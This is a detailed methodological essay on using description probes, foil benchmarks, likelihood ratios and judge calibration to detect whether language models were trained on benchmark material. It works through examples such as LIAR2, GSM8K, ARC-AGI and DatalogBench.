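Useful facts are ones that a stranger could check against the benchmark's paper in a few seconds, such as the names of the tasks, the number of items, what the test-taker receives, the form of the answer and the scoring rule. Odd details, such as an unusual label or an exception in the scoring, are especially valuable because they are hard to guess. Each entry should hold one fact, because it is unclear how to score an entry like "six-way classification of 18,400 statements" when a model gets the labels right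 and the number wrong.

Under the protocol, the scorer writes this list before the first prompt, because someone who writes it afterwards will tend to include details the model got right and forget those it got wrong. The list should also give an acceptable margin of error for each number.

One example is LIAR2, a fake-news dataset from 2024. The facts below come from its description in *DCR*, and the margins are only suggestions.

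| Fact | What counts as correct | Could a model guess it from the name? |
|---|---|---|
| The items are short statements | "Statements", "claims" or similar | Yes |
| The task is to judge how true each one is | Any wording with this meaning | Yes |
| There are six possible labels | "Six", or a list of all six | Only if it knows the older LIAR dataset |
| The training split has about 18,400 statements | Within 5 per cent | No |
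| The validation and test splits have about 2,300 each | Within 5 per cent | No |

The year of publication is not on the list because the standard prompt supplies it. Each version of a benchmark, such as Zeng and Rudzicz's altered Cleanup, needs its own list.

### Correct, wrong, missing or declined

Each fact then gets one of four marks for each answer. It is correct if the answer states it within the margin, wrong if the answer contradicts it, missing if the answer omits it, and declined if the model indicates that it does not know. An answer that gives two different numbers of labels should count as wrong, because otherwise a model could score points by listing possibilities.

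Many evaluations count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that answers falsely. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models about entities and compared the responses with reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference for 38.8 per cent of the entities. But Llama gave false descriptions for 30 per cent and declined most of the rest, while Gemma gave false descriptions for nearly 59 per cent and hardly ever declined. A correct statement from Gemma is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model that almost always answers will sometimes be right by luck.

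Declining also depends heavily on the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75 per cent. Adding one line, which limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. The models had the same knowledge under both prompts, so if a researcher scores "declined" as "wrong", a change of wording like this will look like a difference in what the models learned.

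"Missing" needs its own mark because no model's description of a benchmark covers everything. *Cortex* (2026) includes a typical grading prompt for short factual questions, with the grades correct, incorrect and not attempted. The prompt counts an incomplete answer as incorrect, which makes sense when the question asks for one fact but would fail almost every description. It counts an answer that is too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. Similarly, a vague phrase in a description, such as "a large number of statements", is best marked as missing.

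Each fact in the description should get its own mark, because a model may decline to answer and then make factual claims anyway. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They read 64 of the responses that counted as declining and found specific factual claims about related things in 23 of them. In 11 of those 23, at least some of the information was false. If an answer opens with "I'm not familiar with this benchmark" and then states how many items the benchmark has, that number still needs a mark.

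### Guessable and arbitrary facts

Some facts about a benchmark can be guessed from its name or from common practice, while others are arbitrary choices by its creators. For example, anyone can guess that a dataset called LIAR2 concerns false statements, but not that it has 18,400 training examples.

Arbitrary facts provide most of the evidence, since a fact is informative only to the extent that models exposed to the benchmark get it right more often than unexposed ones. If a benchmark has exactly 1,000 items, a correct item count is poor evidence because 1,000 is a natural guess. Very obscure facts are also of little use, because even a model trained on the benchmark's paper will rarely produce them. The best facts are prominent and hard to guess, such as a number in the abstract that isn't round.

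Random guessing has a known success rate when the answer options are fixed, but not when the model writes a free description. For example, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSense*, tested models' knowledge of software tools with four-option and yes-or-no questions, where random guessing scores 25 and 50 per cent respectively. Even with fixed options, random guessing can be too easy a baseline to beat. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid cells in public data tables and asked models to pick the true values from five options. They compared the models with a random guesser and two guessers that used statistics about the table's values. Benchmarks also have common values, so someone who always guesses that the questions are in English and that the score is the percentage of correct answers will often be right.

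Researchers cannot reliably judge how guessable a fact is, because it is hard to ignore an answer they already know. They therefore have to get the guess rate for each fact from controls.

### Over-claiming in people

Psychologists met this problem when they asked people what they knew. Some respondents claim to recognise almost everything, so a high score may reflect boasting more than knowledge. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, credit a 1972 consumer survey with the basic idea of asking about things that do not exist. Their own questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as historical names, physical sciences and consumer products. Respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Thirty items are foils, invented to seem plausible in their category.

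The hit rate is the share of real items that a respondent claims to know, and the false-positive rate (also called the false-alarm rate) is the share of foils, or invented items, that the respondent claims to know. In a study of 137 students, the hit rate was 44 per cent and the false-positive rate was 25 per cent when any rating above zero counted as a claim.

The two rates together separate knowledge from a readiness to say yes. Paulhus and colleagues measured knowledge with a standard index from signal detection theory:

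$$
d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})
$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A respondent who claims 90 per cent of real items and 90 per cent of foils scores zero, as does one who claims 10 per cent of each. The students' overall rates give a *d'* of about 0.5. A second index measures bias, the general tendency to claim familiarity. Knowledge scores were associated with results on an IQ test, and bias scores with narcissism. Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, again found that the knowledge index was strongly associated with IQ test results.

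In another experiment, Paulhus and colleagues warned some students that certain items did not exist, and those students over-claimed less. Telling a language model not to make things up may have a similar effect, so a false-positive rate applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

*Vocabulary overclaiming* points out two weaknesses in the questionnaire. Foils that sound familiar may attract more claims than others, so the result depends on who wrote them. The questionnaire also never checks whether respondents know the real items they claim to know. The description probe avoids the second weakness by requiring the model to state facts.

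### Foils and other controls for models

Jung and Gonen provide a method for inventing names on a large scale. For events and creative works, they split real names into common patterns and distinctive words, then recombined them to produce names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human", an invented conference. They discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, though a later web search still flagged 4.6 per cent of a sample as real. Human raters found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific. For benchmarks, a researcher could recombine parts of existing names, then search the web and paper databases for matches. The invented name should not be too close to a real one, because models sometimes describe a similar real thing without saying that they have done so.

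The wording of the question changed the false-positive rate. Six widely used open models treated an invented concept as real 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant. On a set of invented technical terms, the same change in wording raised Gemma 3 12B's rate from 33 to 87 per cent. Newer models make the same mistake. Gemini 3.6 Flash supplied meanings for 41.6 per cent of those terms. Asking a model to describe a benchmark resembles asking what a term means, so a test that only asked whether a foil exists would make the model look more careful than it is.

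A model that declines often can have a low false-positive rate even if it can't distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B invented the least in this study, but they also tended to decline more often on common, real concepts. Only the hit rate on real benchmarks can show whether a model distinguishes them from invented ones or declines in both cases.

Asking about an invented benchmark shows how readily a model makes up a description, but not how often it guesses correctly, because an invented benchmark has no true facts. To measure correct guesses, the researcher can use a real benchmark published after the training cut-off and list its facts in the usual way. Any correct mark is then a lucky guess or a reasonable inference, provided the material did not reach the developer through users' queries. The new benchmark should resemble the benchmark under study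 in subject and format, since some kinds of benchmark are more predictable than others.

Another way to estimate the guess rate for each fact is to have an older model, whose training data ended before the benchmark came out, answer the same list. Older models are usually worse guessers than new ones, so this rate will tend to be too low. The researcher can also give only the benchmark's name to people who work in the field but have never come across it. Their guesses will quickly show which "arbitrary" facts are actually conventional, though people may guess differently from a model.

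These controls estimate the hit rate of unexposed models. The hit rate of exposed models is harder to obtain because few developers disclose their training data. *DCR* solved this by continuing the training of nine open models on chosen texts. Its results also show the danger of relying on general knowledge. One small model, InstructLM-500M, started with a contamination figure of zero for LIAR2. Training on news articles and on fake-news research that did not cite the dataset raised the figure to about 21 per cent. Papers related to the dataset itself took it only a little higher, to 25 per cent. *DCR* counts both kinds of text as contamination, so the 21 per cent is not an error by its definition. But a researcher who wants to detect exposure to a particular benchmark needs facts that the news articles and general research could not have supplied.

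### A hypothetical example

Invented numbers can show how much the kinds of fact matter. Suppose a list has six guessable facts and four arbitrary ones, and that controls have produced these rates:

| Kind of fact | Exposed models correct | Unexposed models correct | Ratio if correct | Ratio if not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Arbitrary | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |

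The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a result is if the model was exposed than if it was not. For a correct arbitrary fact, it is 0.5 divided by 0.05, or 10. For one the model does not get right, it is 0.5 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53. If the facts are independent, the ratios multiply.

Consider a model that gets all six guessable facts and two of the four arbitrary ones:

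$$
\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{6}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^{2}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^{2}\approx 11.39\times 100\times 0.277\approx 315
$$

The answer is about 315 times more probable from an exposed model. A second model gets the six guessable facts and none of the arbitrary ones:

$$
\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{6}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^{4}\approx 11.39\times 0.0767\approx 0.87
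$$

This ratio is slightly below 1, so the second description is very weak evidence against exposure. Yet six of its ten facts were right, compared with eight for the first model, and a reader would probably find both descriptions impressive. Scoring them as 60% and 80% would hide nearly all of the difference in how strongly they suggest exposure.

To find the probability of exposure, the researcher multiplies the likelihood ratio by the odds of exposure before the probe and converts the result to a probability. If the odds were 1 to 4, a ratio of 315 would raise them to about 79 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The calculation treats wrong, missing and declined facts alike. With enough control data, the researcher could give each mark its own ratio, because exposed models may not make confident errors as often as they say "I don't know".

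The figure of 315 is too high, because facts from one page are not independent. Suppose all four arbitrary facts appear in the benchmark's abstract. Suppose also that half of the exposed models have retained the abstract and give each fact with a probability of 90 per cent, while the other half have retained little of it and give each fact with a probability of 10 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent per fact, but most exposed models now get nearly all the arbitrary facts or nearly none, so they rarely get two and miss two. The probability of getting those particular two and missing the others falls from 0.0625 to 0.0081. The ratio for the arbitrary facts therefore drops from 27.7 to 3.6, and the total drops from 315 to about 41.

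The guessable facts probably also depend on one another. A model that guesses from the name that a benchmark contains arithmetic stories can then infer the format, the type of answer and the scoring. If the six facts were always all right or all wrong, they would contribute a ratio of 1.5 instead of 11.4, and the total would be about 5.

Dependence between facts can also raise the ratio. If the model had got all four arbitrary facts right, the assumption about the abstract would have made the ratio about five times higher. Unexposed models can also get several facts at once from a related page. LIAR2 has the same number of labels as the older LIAR, so a model that knows LIAR may describe LIAR2 well. It is safest to treat facts that could come from the same sentence as one fact, and to compare a model's whole pattern of marks with the controls' patterns.

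### Human and model judges

Someone has to decide whether a phrase like "roughly eighteen thousand claims" matches the list of facts. People can mark a small study by hand, but with ten facts on the list, the protocol's 40 answers per model require 400 marks. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge.

Any judge needs the source document, or at least the list of facts with its margins. The judge in the audit by *FrontierOR* (2026) had the full paper. A model judge that relies on memory may share the errors of the model under test, as two models shared an error about the zap in Cleanup. It also helps to hide from the judge which model wrote an answer and whether the benchmark is a foil.

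Annotators agree most when the questions are narrow. Hathidara and colleagues had three annotators answer their test questions with the full description of each tool in front of them. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 1.000 for the four-option questions and 0.973 for the yes-or-no questions. It was only 0.805 when the annotators chose which of 14 tools suited a user's request. "Does the answer state that there are six labels?" is a narrow question, while "Is this a good description?" is even broader than the tool-selection task. Two people should mark a sample of the answers separately, and if they often disagree about a fact, its entry on the list probably needs rewriting.

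Moon's study compares judges more directly. On a random sample of 240 replies, the main model judge agreed with human-checked labels 97.1 per cent of the time, and a second model agreed 95.4 per cent of the time. A simple program that looked for accepted answers and standard refusal phrases agreed 83.8 per cent of the time. Two of the study's hypothesis tests gave different results with the simple program, so the choice of judge can change a conclusion. These replies answered short factual questions, and long descriptions are probably harder to mark.

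Even a good judge distorts the rates that matter most here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Suppose both are 95 per cent. If unexposed models get an arbitrary fact right 5 per cent of the time, the judge will record 9.5 per cent, because it also marks some of the many incorrect answers as correct. If exposed models get it right 50 per cent of the time, the judge will still record 50 per cent, because its errors in each direction cancel out. The likelihood ratio for a correct arbitrary fact therefore falls from 10 to about 5. A researcher who takes the 5 per cent from hand-marked controls but lets the judge mark the real answers will use a ratio of 10 when it should be about 5.

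If people mark a sample that the judge has also marked, both of the judge's error rates can be estimated from it and used to correct the totals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the sample's size, the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and whether the published scores are corrected. It also warns against assuming that one set of error rates applies to every model. A judge might, for example, be more lenient towards fluent answers. For a description probe, the sample should include answers about foils and recent benchmarks, because these give the judge the most opportunities to accept something false.

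### Small samples and what to report

Ten answers are enough to show that a model has learned a fact well, but not to measure precisely how often it states a fact. If a fact appears in two answers out of ten, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 6 to 51 per cent.

The controls need larger samples, because the likelihood ratio depends on small false-positive rates. If a researcher tests 20 recent benchmarks and the model never guesses a comparable arbitrary fact, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A correct arbitrary fact would then have a ratio of 3.6 instead of the 10 in the example.

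The researcher should count each correct fact only once, however many runs repeat it. If all ten answers give the right number of labels, the model produces this fact reliably, but a lucky guess that it makes every time would look the same.

A short list also limits what a significance test can show. Silvestri and colleagues compared each model with a guesser on the same questions and counted the questions that only one of them got right. They required a result that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. On a list of ten facts, a model would pass an exact version of this test only if it got at least seven facts right that the guesser missed, and missed none that the guesser got right. Few descriptions will do that, particularly if most of the list is guessable. The test also assumes that the facts are independent.

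A single verdict leaves out most of this information. Silvestri and colleagues object to an earlier method for data tables because it reports exposure only as yes or no. The three labels of Sainz and colleagues are a little finer, but "suspicious" covers both a model that states the format correctly and one that also gives six arbitrary numbers correctly. It is more useful to publish the whole list with the four counts for each fact, the guess rate from the controls and the saved answers. An entry might read "six labels: 7 correct, 2 wrong, 1 missing; correct in 3 of 20 control answers". A reader who thinks the controls were too easy can then substitute another guess rate and repeat the calculation.

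## What a correct description shows

If a model describes a benchmark better than the controls do, that is evidence that its training data contained text about the benchmark, unless the model worked out the description from the prompt, found it with a search tool or learned it from a different test. It is much weaker evidence that the training data contained the test items and that the model retained them, because most writing about a benchmark includes few or none of its items.

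### Names, prompts and search tools

A paper's title can reveal both a problem and the method for solving it, as in "A branch-and-price algorithm for crew scheduling" (an invented example). FrontierOR takes its tasks from papers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, and its makers rewrote the task descriptions to leave out titles, authors and citations. *FrontierOR* reports an audit in which each model received only the title of a source paper and had to describe the problem and the design of the algorithm. Because the title could give away part of the answer, the judge looked for accurate details that were specific to the paper and that the title alone was unlikely to suggest. For other benchmarks, the older models used as controls can show which details can be guessed from a title.

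A less informative label removes most of this difficulty. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), which sets out a competition based on the benchmark, gives each problem a short label for its source paper, such as "barnhart2000". The label gives no information about the problem, so a model that describes the problem correctly probably knows the paper, though it may not have been trained on the benchmark.

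The rest of the prompt can also reveal details of the benchmark, as the Cleanup prompt did by mentioning that a zap disables its target. Sample items reveal more, because they show the model the format and typical values. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), a paper on tabular datasets, avoids this with zero-knowledge prompting. The prompt contains examples from other datasets, which show the model what kind of output to produce but reveal nothing about the dataset under test. A description probe could do the same by including a finished description of an unrelated benchmark.

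Search tools can supply facts that a model has not memorised. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark published after a model's training cut-off is still vulnerable if the model can look it up during the test. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DATALOGBENCH*, faced this problem because the source programs for their coding agents' tasks were all public. They ran the agents in a container that could connect only to the model's provider, and confirmed that a public web address failed to resolve from inside it. Someone testing a commercial chat product cannot inspect its connections, but can ask about a benchmark released last week. If the model gets the arbitrary facts right, it is almost certainly searching.

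### Text about the benchmark

In a second paper titled *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 datasets. One contains credit data from the company FICO, which people can download only after signing a data usage agreement. Both models could name its columns and give their possible values, presumably from papers and documentation, but neither showed any sign of having memorised its rows. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4 several consecutive rows and asked for the next one. It was exactly right once in 25 attempts, which is unsurprising because 5.6 per cent of the rows are duplicates. On Iris, a much-copied table of flower measurements, it was right 22 times out of 25. GPT-4 could therefore have described both datasets well, even though it had memorised only Iris.

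The GPT-4 version in the main tests could not give the column names of Spaceship Titanic, an artificial dataset from 2022. A later version could give the names and the possible values but, like the earlier one, showed no evidence of having memorised any rows.

Tutorials often print the top of a file, so a model may have memorised those lines without memorising the rest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the first rows of Adult, a dataset about incomes, and of California Housing, but Bordt and colleagues found no evidence that the models had memorised rows from random positions in either file. They note that first rows are common in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its output. Asking for material from random positions exposes this partial knowledge.

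Leaderboards and product announcements also spread a benchmark's name without its items. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported ARC-AGI scores in public documents about their models in 2025. Later training data therefore probably includes many pages that discuss the benchmark without showing a puzzle. A model that can quote past scores but can't explain what a task looks like has probably learned from pages like these.

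Some texts about a benchmark reprint one or two of its items. Xu and colleagues traced one GPQA question to a blog post that quoted it, with permission but without the answer, to show how hard the benchmark is. A question from OpenbookQA, a school-level science benchmark, appeared as a worked example in a research paper about answering such questions. It asks what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and the paper included the correct answer, a gecko.

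These reprints matter because a common test for exposure requires only one match. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) formalises the assumption behind prompts that give a dataset's name, split and format and ask for examples. Such a test classifies a dataset *D* as seen if

$$
\exists x \in D:\; S(M(x_m),x)\ge\tau_m
$$

Here $x_m$ is the prompt, $M(x_m)$ is the set of examples the model generates, *S* is the highest similarity between any of them and a real item *x*, and $\tau_m$ is the threshold for a match. A model whose training data included the paper with the hawk question, but not the benchmark itself, could pass by reproducing that question.

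Researchers can find out which benchmark items are in circulation and discount them when a model recites them. Xu and colleagues offer a public tool that searches several large web collections and retrieves the page around each match. If a model recited two of GPQA's 448 questions and both were among the four that appeared in the January 2025 crawl, this would suggest that it learned them from reprints, since two questions drawn at random would both be among those four only about once in 17,000 draws. This evidence would not be conclusive, because models retain repeated text best, so a model trained on the whole file might also recite the quoted questions first.

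### Older tests and source documents

Many benchmarks are based on older material, and a model may have learned only the original. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests language models on classic experiments on human behaviour. In one, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Under the standard rule, both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Any model that has learned some economics can describe this game. The study includes a recognition probe, which shows a model the instructions in a separate session and records whether it can name the experiment. A correct answer shows that the model has learned about the experiment, which may have been in textbooks for decades before it was used in a benchmark.

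The study also included versions with changed payoffs. In one, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points. To test whether a model has learned about this benchmark and not just about the ultimatum game, a researcher could ask what a responder receives after a rejection. A model that answers "nothing" is describing the original ultimatum game.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can serve the same purpose. Xu and colleagues found an MMLU question on a practice-question website, with the options in a different order. A model that recites the question in the website's order probably learned it there. It has retained a test item, so its training data was contaminated, but it may never have trained on anything that mentions MMLU. So the third statement in the chain from description to score can be true of an item even when the second is false.

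A benchmark's source documents can also be public while the benchmark is private. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination and give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark whose makers wrote the questions from published case reports. FrontierOR's source papers were likewise available before the benchmark existed. A model that describes a source paper's algorithm in detail has shown exposure to the paper. To test exposure to FrontierOR itself, a researcher would have to ask about details its makers added, such as the number of problem instances with reference solutions, which is 1,080 in the audited release.

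### Which version did the model describe?

A model may correctly describe a version of the benchmark that nobody is running, as Zeng and Rudzicz found with Cleanup. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and its subset SWE-bench Verified has 500, so a model that says SWE-bench Verified has 2,294 tasks has probably learned about the full SWE-bench.

Only facts that differ between versions can show which one a model knows. If a fact is true of both, a model is equally likely to get it right whichever version it learned, so the likelihood ratio is 1. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games. A model that describes ARC-AGI as a set of grid puzzles has learned about one of the first two versions, but the description is not enough to tell which.

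Private splits are harder to deal with, because they usually share every general feature with the public ones. ARC-AGI's official scores come from private tasks, but ARC Prize (2025), which runs the competition, believes that models are now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 anyway. It attributes this to the public and private tasks being too similar, so that a model trained on plenty of public material gains an advantage on the private set. It cannot tell whether developers are doing this deliberately.

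A model could describe ARC-AGI well if it had read only articles about the benchmark, or if the private tasks had leaked into its training data. Questions about the format or scoring can't distinguish these cases. A researcher would need to test for memorisation of particular private items, and sending those items to a commercial model might itself leak them.

### DatalogBench and the obvious name

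A detail may match the source exactly by coincidence, even if the prompt did not supply it. DatalogBench provides unusually good data on how often this happens. Datalog is a programming language for deriving facts from other facts. For example, a short Datalog program can take a list of direct flights and derive every pair of cities connected by air, with any number of stops.

Li and colleagues collected 136 programming tasks from four public sources and renamed the data tables that the programs use. The prompt lists the new names of the input and output tables, but many programs also need intermediate tables, which the model has to name itself. If the model picks a name that appears in the public source but not in the prompt, it may be remembering the source. They found 1,831 such names in 10,608 programs written by six models and two coding agents.

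They then compared these with the names in their own reference programs, the correct solutions that come with the benchmark.

| Where else the name appears | Occurrences | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|
| In the reference program for the same task | 638 | 35% |
| Only in reference programs for other tasks | 589 | 32% |
| In no reference program | 604 | 33% |

Li and colleagues report that their annotators chose the 638 names independently. If an annotator and the programmer who wrote the source program both arrived at a name, a model could too. The next 589 are part of the benchmark's ordinary vocabulary. Most of the remaining 604 are also generic: "Reach" accounts for 307, "Ancestor" for 67 and "PointsTo" for 46. A programmer who needs a table of the places that can be reached will often call it "Reach". Excluding these three names leaves 184 matches, a tenth of the original total.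 Some of those may also be ordinary words, and the search sometimes matched text that was not code.

A match is evidence of recall only to the extent that someone who had never seen the source would have chosen a different name. The task itself suggests most of the 1,831 matching words, so counting them all as recall would overstate it. However, the figures do not rule out recall. A model that had learned "Reach" from the source program would have written the same word, and this search would miss a model that had copied the program's structure under new names.

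The annotators' choices were probably less independent than Li and colleagues suggest. Many reference programs are adapted from the public sources, and the renaming was more thorough for some tasks than for others, so some of the 638 names may be left over from the originals. Programmers who had seen only the prompts would provide a cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues also compared scores on 27 tasks never published in Datalog with scores on the rest. The models did slightly better on the 27, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether memory helped.

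A description of a benchmark can also be correct by coincidence. Someone asked to design an arithmetic test for schoolchildren would probably choose short word problems with a single number as the answer, much like those in GSM8K. Details that a designer would naturally choose are weak evidence that the model has seen the benchmark, however specific they sound.

### Details that are hard to explain without exposure

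A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long random identifier by chance. Benchmark makers put such identifiers, called canary strings, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, popularised the practice. Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, and the post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* takes this as a sign that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

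The string alone is not enough to support that conclusion. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a follow-up to that post, notes that the string also appears in blog posts about evaluations and that other benchmarks built their own canaries from it. Google does not filter its data by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says the company instead removes text that contains benchmark questions. A blog post that printed the string but quoted no questions would pass this filter, so Gemini could have learned the string without seeing any items. The follow-up argues that this method misses benchmarks Google did not think to exclude, so Gemini could also have seen the items.

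Knowledge of a benchmark's arbitrary conventions is nearly as persuasive. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of digits, while people see them as grids of colours. ARC Prize's test prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". Both colours are correct and unlikely to have come from another familiar scheme, since the standard codes for text terminals make 3 yellow and 6 cyan. ARC Prize infers that the model has learned a good deal of ARC data. This is strong evidence of exposure, but a model could learn the colours from an article or viewing software without retaining any puzzles.

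*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result under the heading of memorisation. In the experiment, a language model received all the rows of a dataset except those in one class, then had to classify the missing rows. Eight conventional methods scored zero because they could not produce a label that was absent from their training data. The language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for Iris and for a breast cancer dataset. It must have had some information about the data beforehand, but it did not need to have memorised rows. Knowledge that Iris covers three species, and roughly how their petals differ, is enough to give the missing name to any flower that does not resemble the other two.

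Details within the items are better evidence of retention. Bordt and colleagues stress that the strength of this evidence depends on what a row contains. Iris has many near-duplicates, so a model may be able to predict some rows without having memorised them. A medical dataset with each patient's glucose level, blood pressure and body mass index is much less predictable, so a model that consistently reproduces even a few of its rows has almost certainly memorised them.

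Errors are especially good evidence, such as the labelling mistakes that ChatGPT reproduced from CoNLL-03. An error can also identify which copy the model learned from. Xu and colleagues found that most of the GSM8K matches in a 2025 web crawl came from another dataset, which reuses the problems with deliberately faulty steps and wrong final answers to test whether models can spot mistakes. A model that recited a GSM8K problem with one of those wrong answers would have learned it from the altered dataset. A typo can also identify the copy if other copies correct it. But critics often quote a benchmark's mistakes, so the researcher should first check whether the error has appeared elsewhere.

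The table below ranks these details from weakest to strongest as evidence that a model has retained items. The ranking applies when search was off and the prompt did not supply the detail.

| Detail in the answer | Evidence of exposure to the benchmark | Evidence that the model retained items |
|---|---|---|
| Features that follow from the name or purpose | Very weak | None |
| Arbitrary facts from the paper, such as an unusual number of items | Strong if controls rarely guess them | None |
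| A natural term that matches the source | Weak | Very weak |
| A canary string or an arbitrary colour code | Very strong, though the text may have concerned a related benchmark | Weak |
| An item that papers or tutorials reprint | Strong, unless the item is older than the benchmark | Strong for that item only |
| Several unpublicised items with unpredictable values, typos or errors | Very strong, unless they come from an older source | Very strong for those items, and suggestive for the rest |

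A description probe asks about the benchmark as a whole, so it mostly produces details from the first three rows. Models sometimes give an example task without being asked, and the researcher should compare it with the real items. If it matches an item that no paper or web page seems to quote, the example is better evidence of memorised items than the rest of the description.

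## What a failed description shows

A model may fail to describe a benchmark because it never trained on any text about it. But it may also have memorised the test items without learning to connect them with the benchmark's name, or have learned in later training to decline such questions. Some models cannot follow the request at all. A failure is weaker evidence against contamination if contaminated models often fail too, and researchers rarely measure how often they do.

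### Test items without the benchmark's name

A test file is typically a list of records, each with a question and an answer. The benchmark's name is in the file name or web address, and a developer who extracts the text for training may leave both out. Developers also cut long documents into pieces, so most pieces lack a name that appears only at the top of the file. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some base models, given a few items from a benchmark, write out others from the same test set. The sample prompts printed in the paper do not name the benchmark.

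Reworded versions of benchmark items are even less clearly connected to the benchmark. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list. In Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that does the same thing by a different method. Learning from it would help a model solve the item, but nothing in the function connects it with MBPP. They found duplicates of this kind for 76 per cent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They expect memorisation tests to miss the effect of such duplicates because these tests usually compare strings.

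A description probe doesn't compare strings, but it will also miss reworded test items if they appeared in the training data without the benchmark's name. Those items may still raise the score. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are natural duplicates of test items. When they trained models on synthetic duplicates of MuSR items at that rate, accuracy on other MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

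*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a corpus of about 2.83 trillion tokens made by translating English documents into 22 Indian languages. NVIDIA trained its own model on only a small part of the corpus but is releasing the rest for other developers. It designed the translation prompts to preserve facts, mathematical expressions and code, so a GSM8K problem translated into Hindi would keep its answer.

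A page that names the benchmark would probably still name it after translation, so a description probe is more likely to detect translated data than a test that looks for exact wording. But a model may not recall in English everything it learned in Hindi, so a researcher who suspects translated data should repeat the probe in the language of the translation.

### Recall in one direction

A model that learns "A is B" from its training text often fails to learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called this *The Reversal Curse*. When they asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it was right 79 per cent of the time, but when they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right 33 per cent of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models could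 not say who composed it. The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so the problem lies in recall rather than logic.

A description probe gives the model a benchmark's name and asks for its content. A paper that begins "GSM8K consists of" trains the association in that direction, while a blog post that quotes a question and then adds that it comes from GPQA trains the opposite one. A model that has learned only from such posts might recognise the question as one of GPQA's and still be unable to describe GPQA. This problem, the reversal curse, should matter most for obscure benchmarks, because people write about famous ones in both orders.

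Multiple-choice questions are only a partial remedy. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models could reverse a fact from a biography when the question offered both the name and the description, but only when the biography put the name first. The blog post about GPQA puts the description first.

Vetto, a company that has released its own version of ProgramBench, applies the reversal curse to programming. ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs are open source, so a model may well have trained on the original code. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues that such a model may still be unable to recall the code from the program's behaviour. This argument rests on an analogy, not a measurement, and the analogy is loose because the agent also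 receives the program's documentation, which may well identify the program.

A researcher can also test the opposite direction by showing the model an item and asking which benchmark it comes from. The recognition probe for classic experiments works like this, but published cases with benchmark items are hard to find. In the closest case, *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared simulated survey answers with published results to study whether language models can stand in for respondents. Because the models might have learned those results in training, Doudkin also asked three of them which source their estimates came from. The models named the right organisation or survey in 30 of 90 replies.

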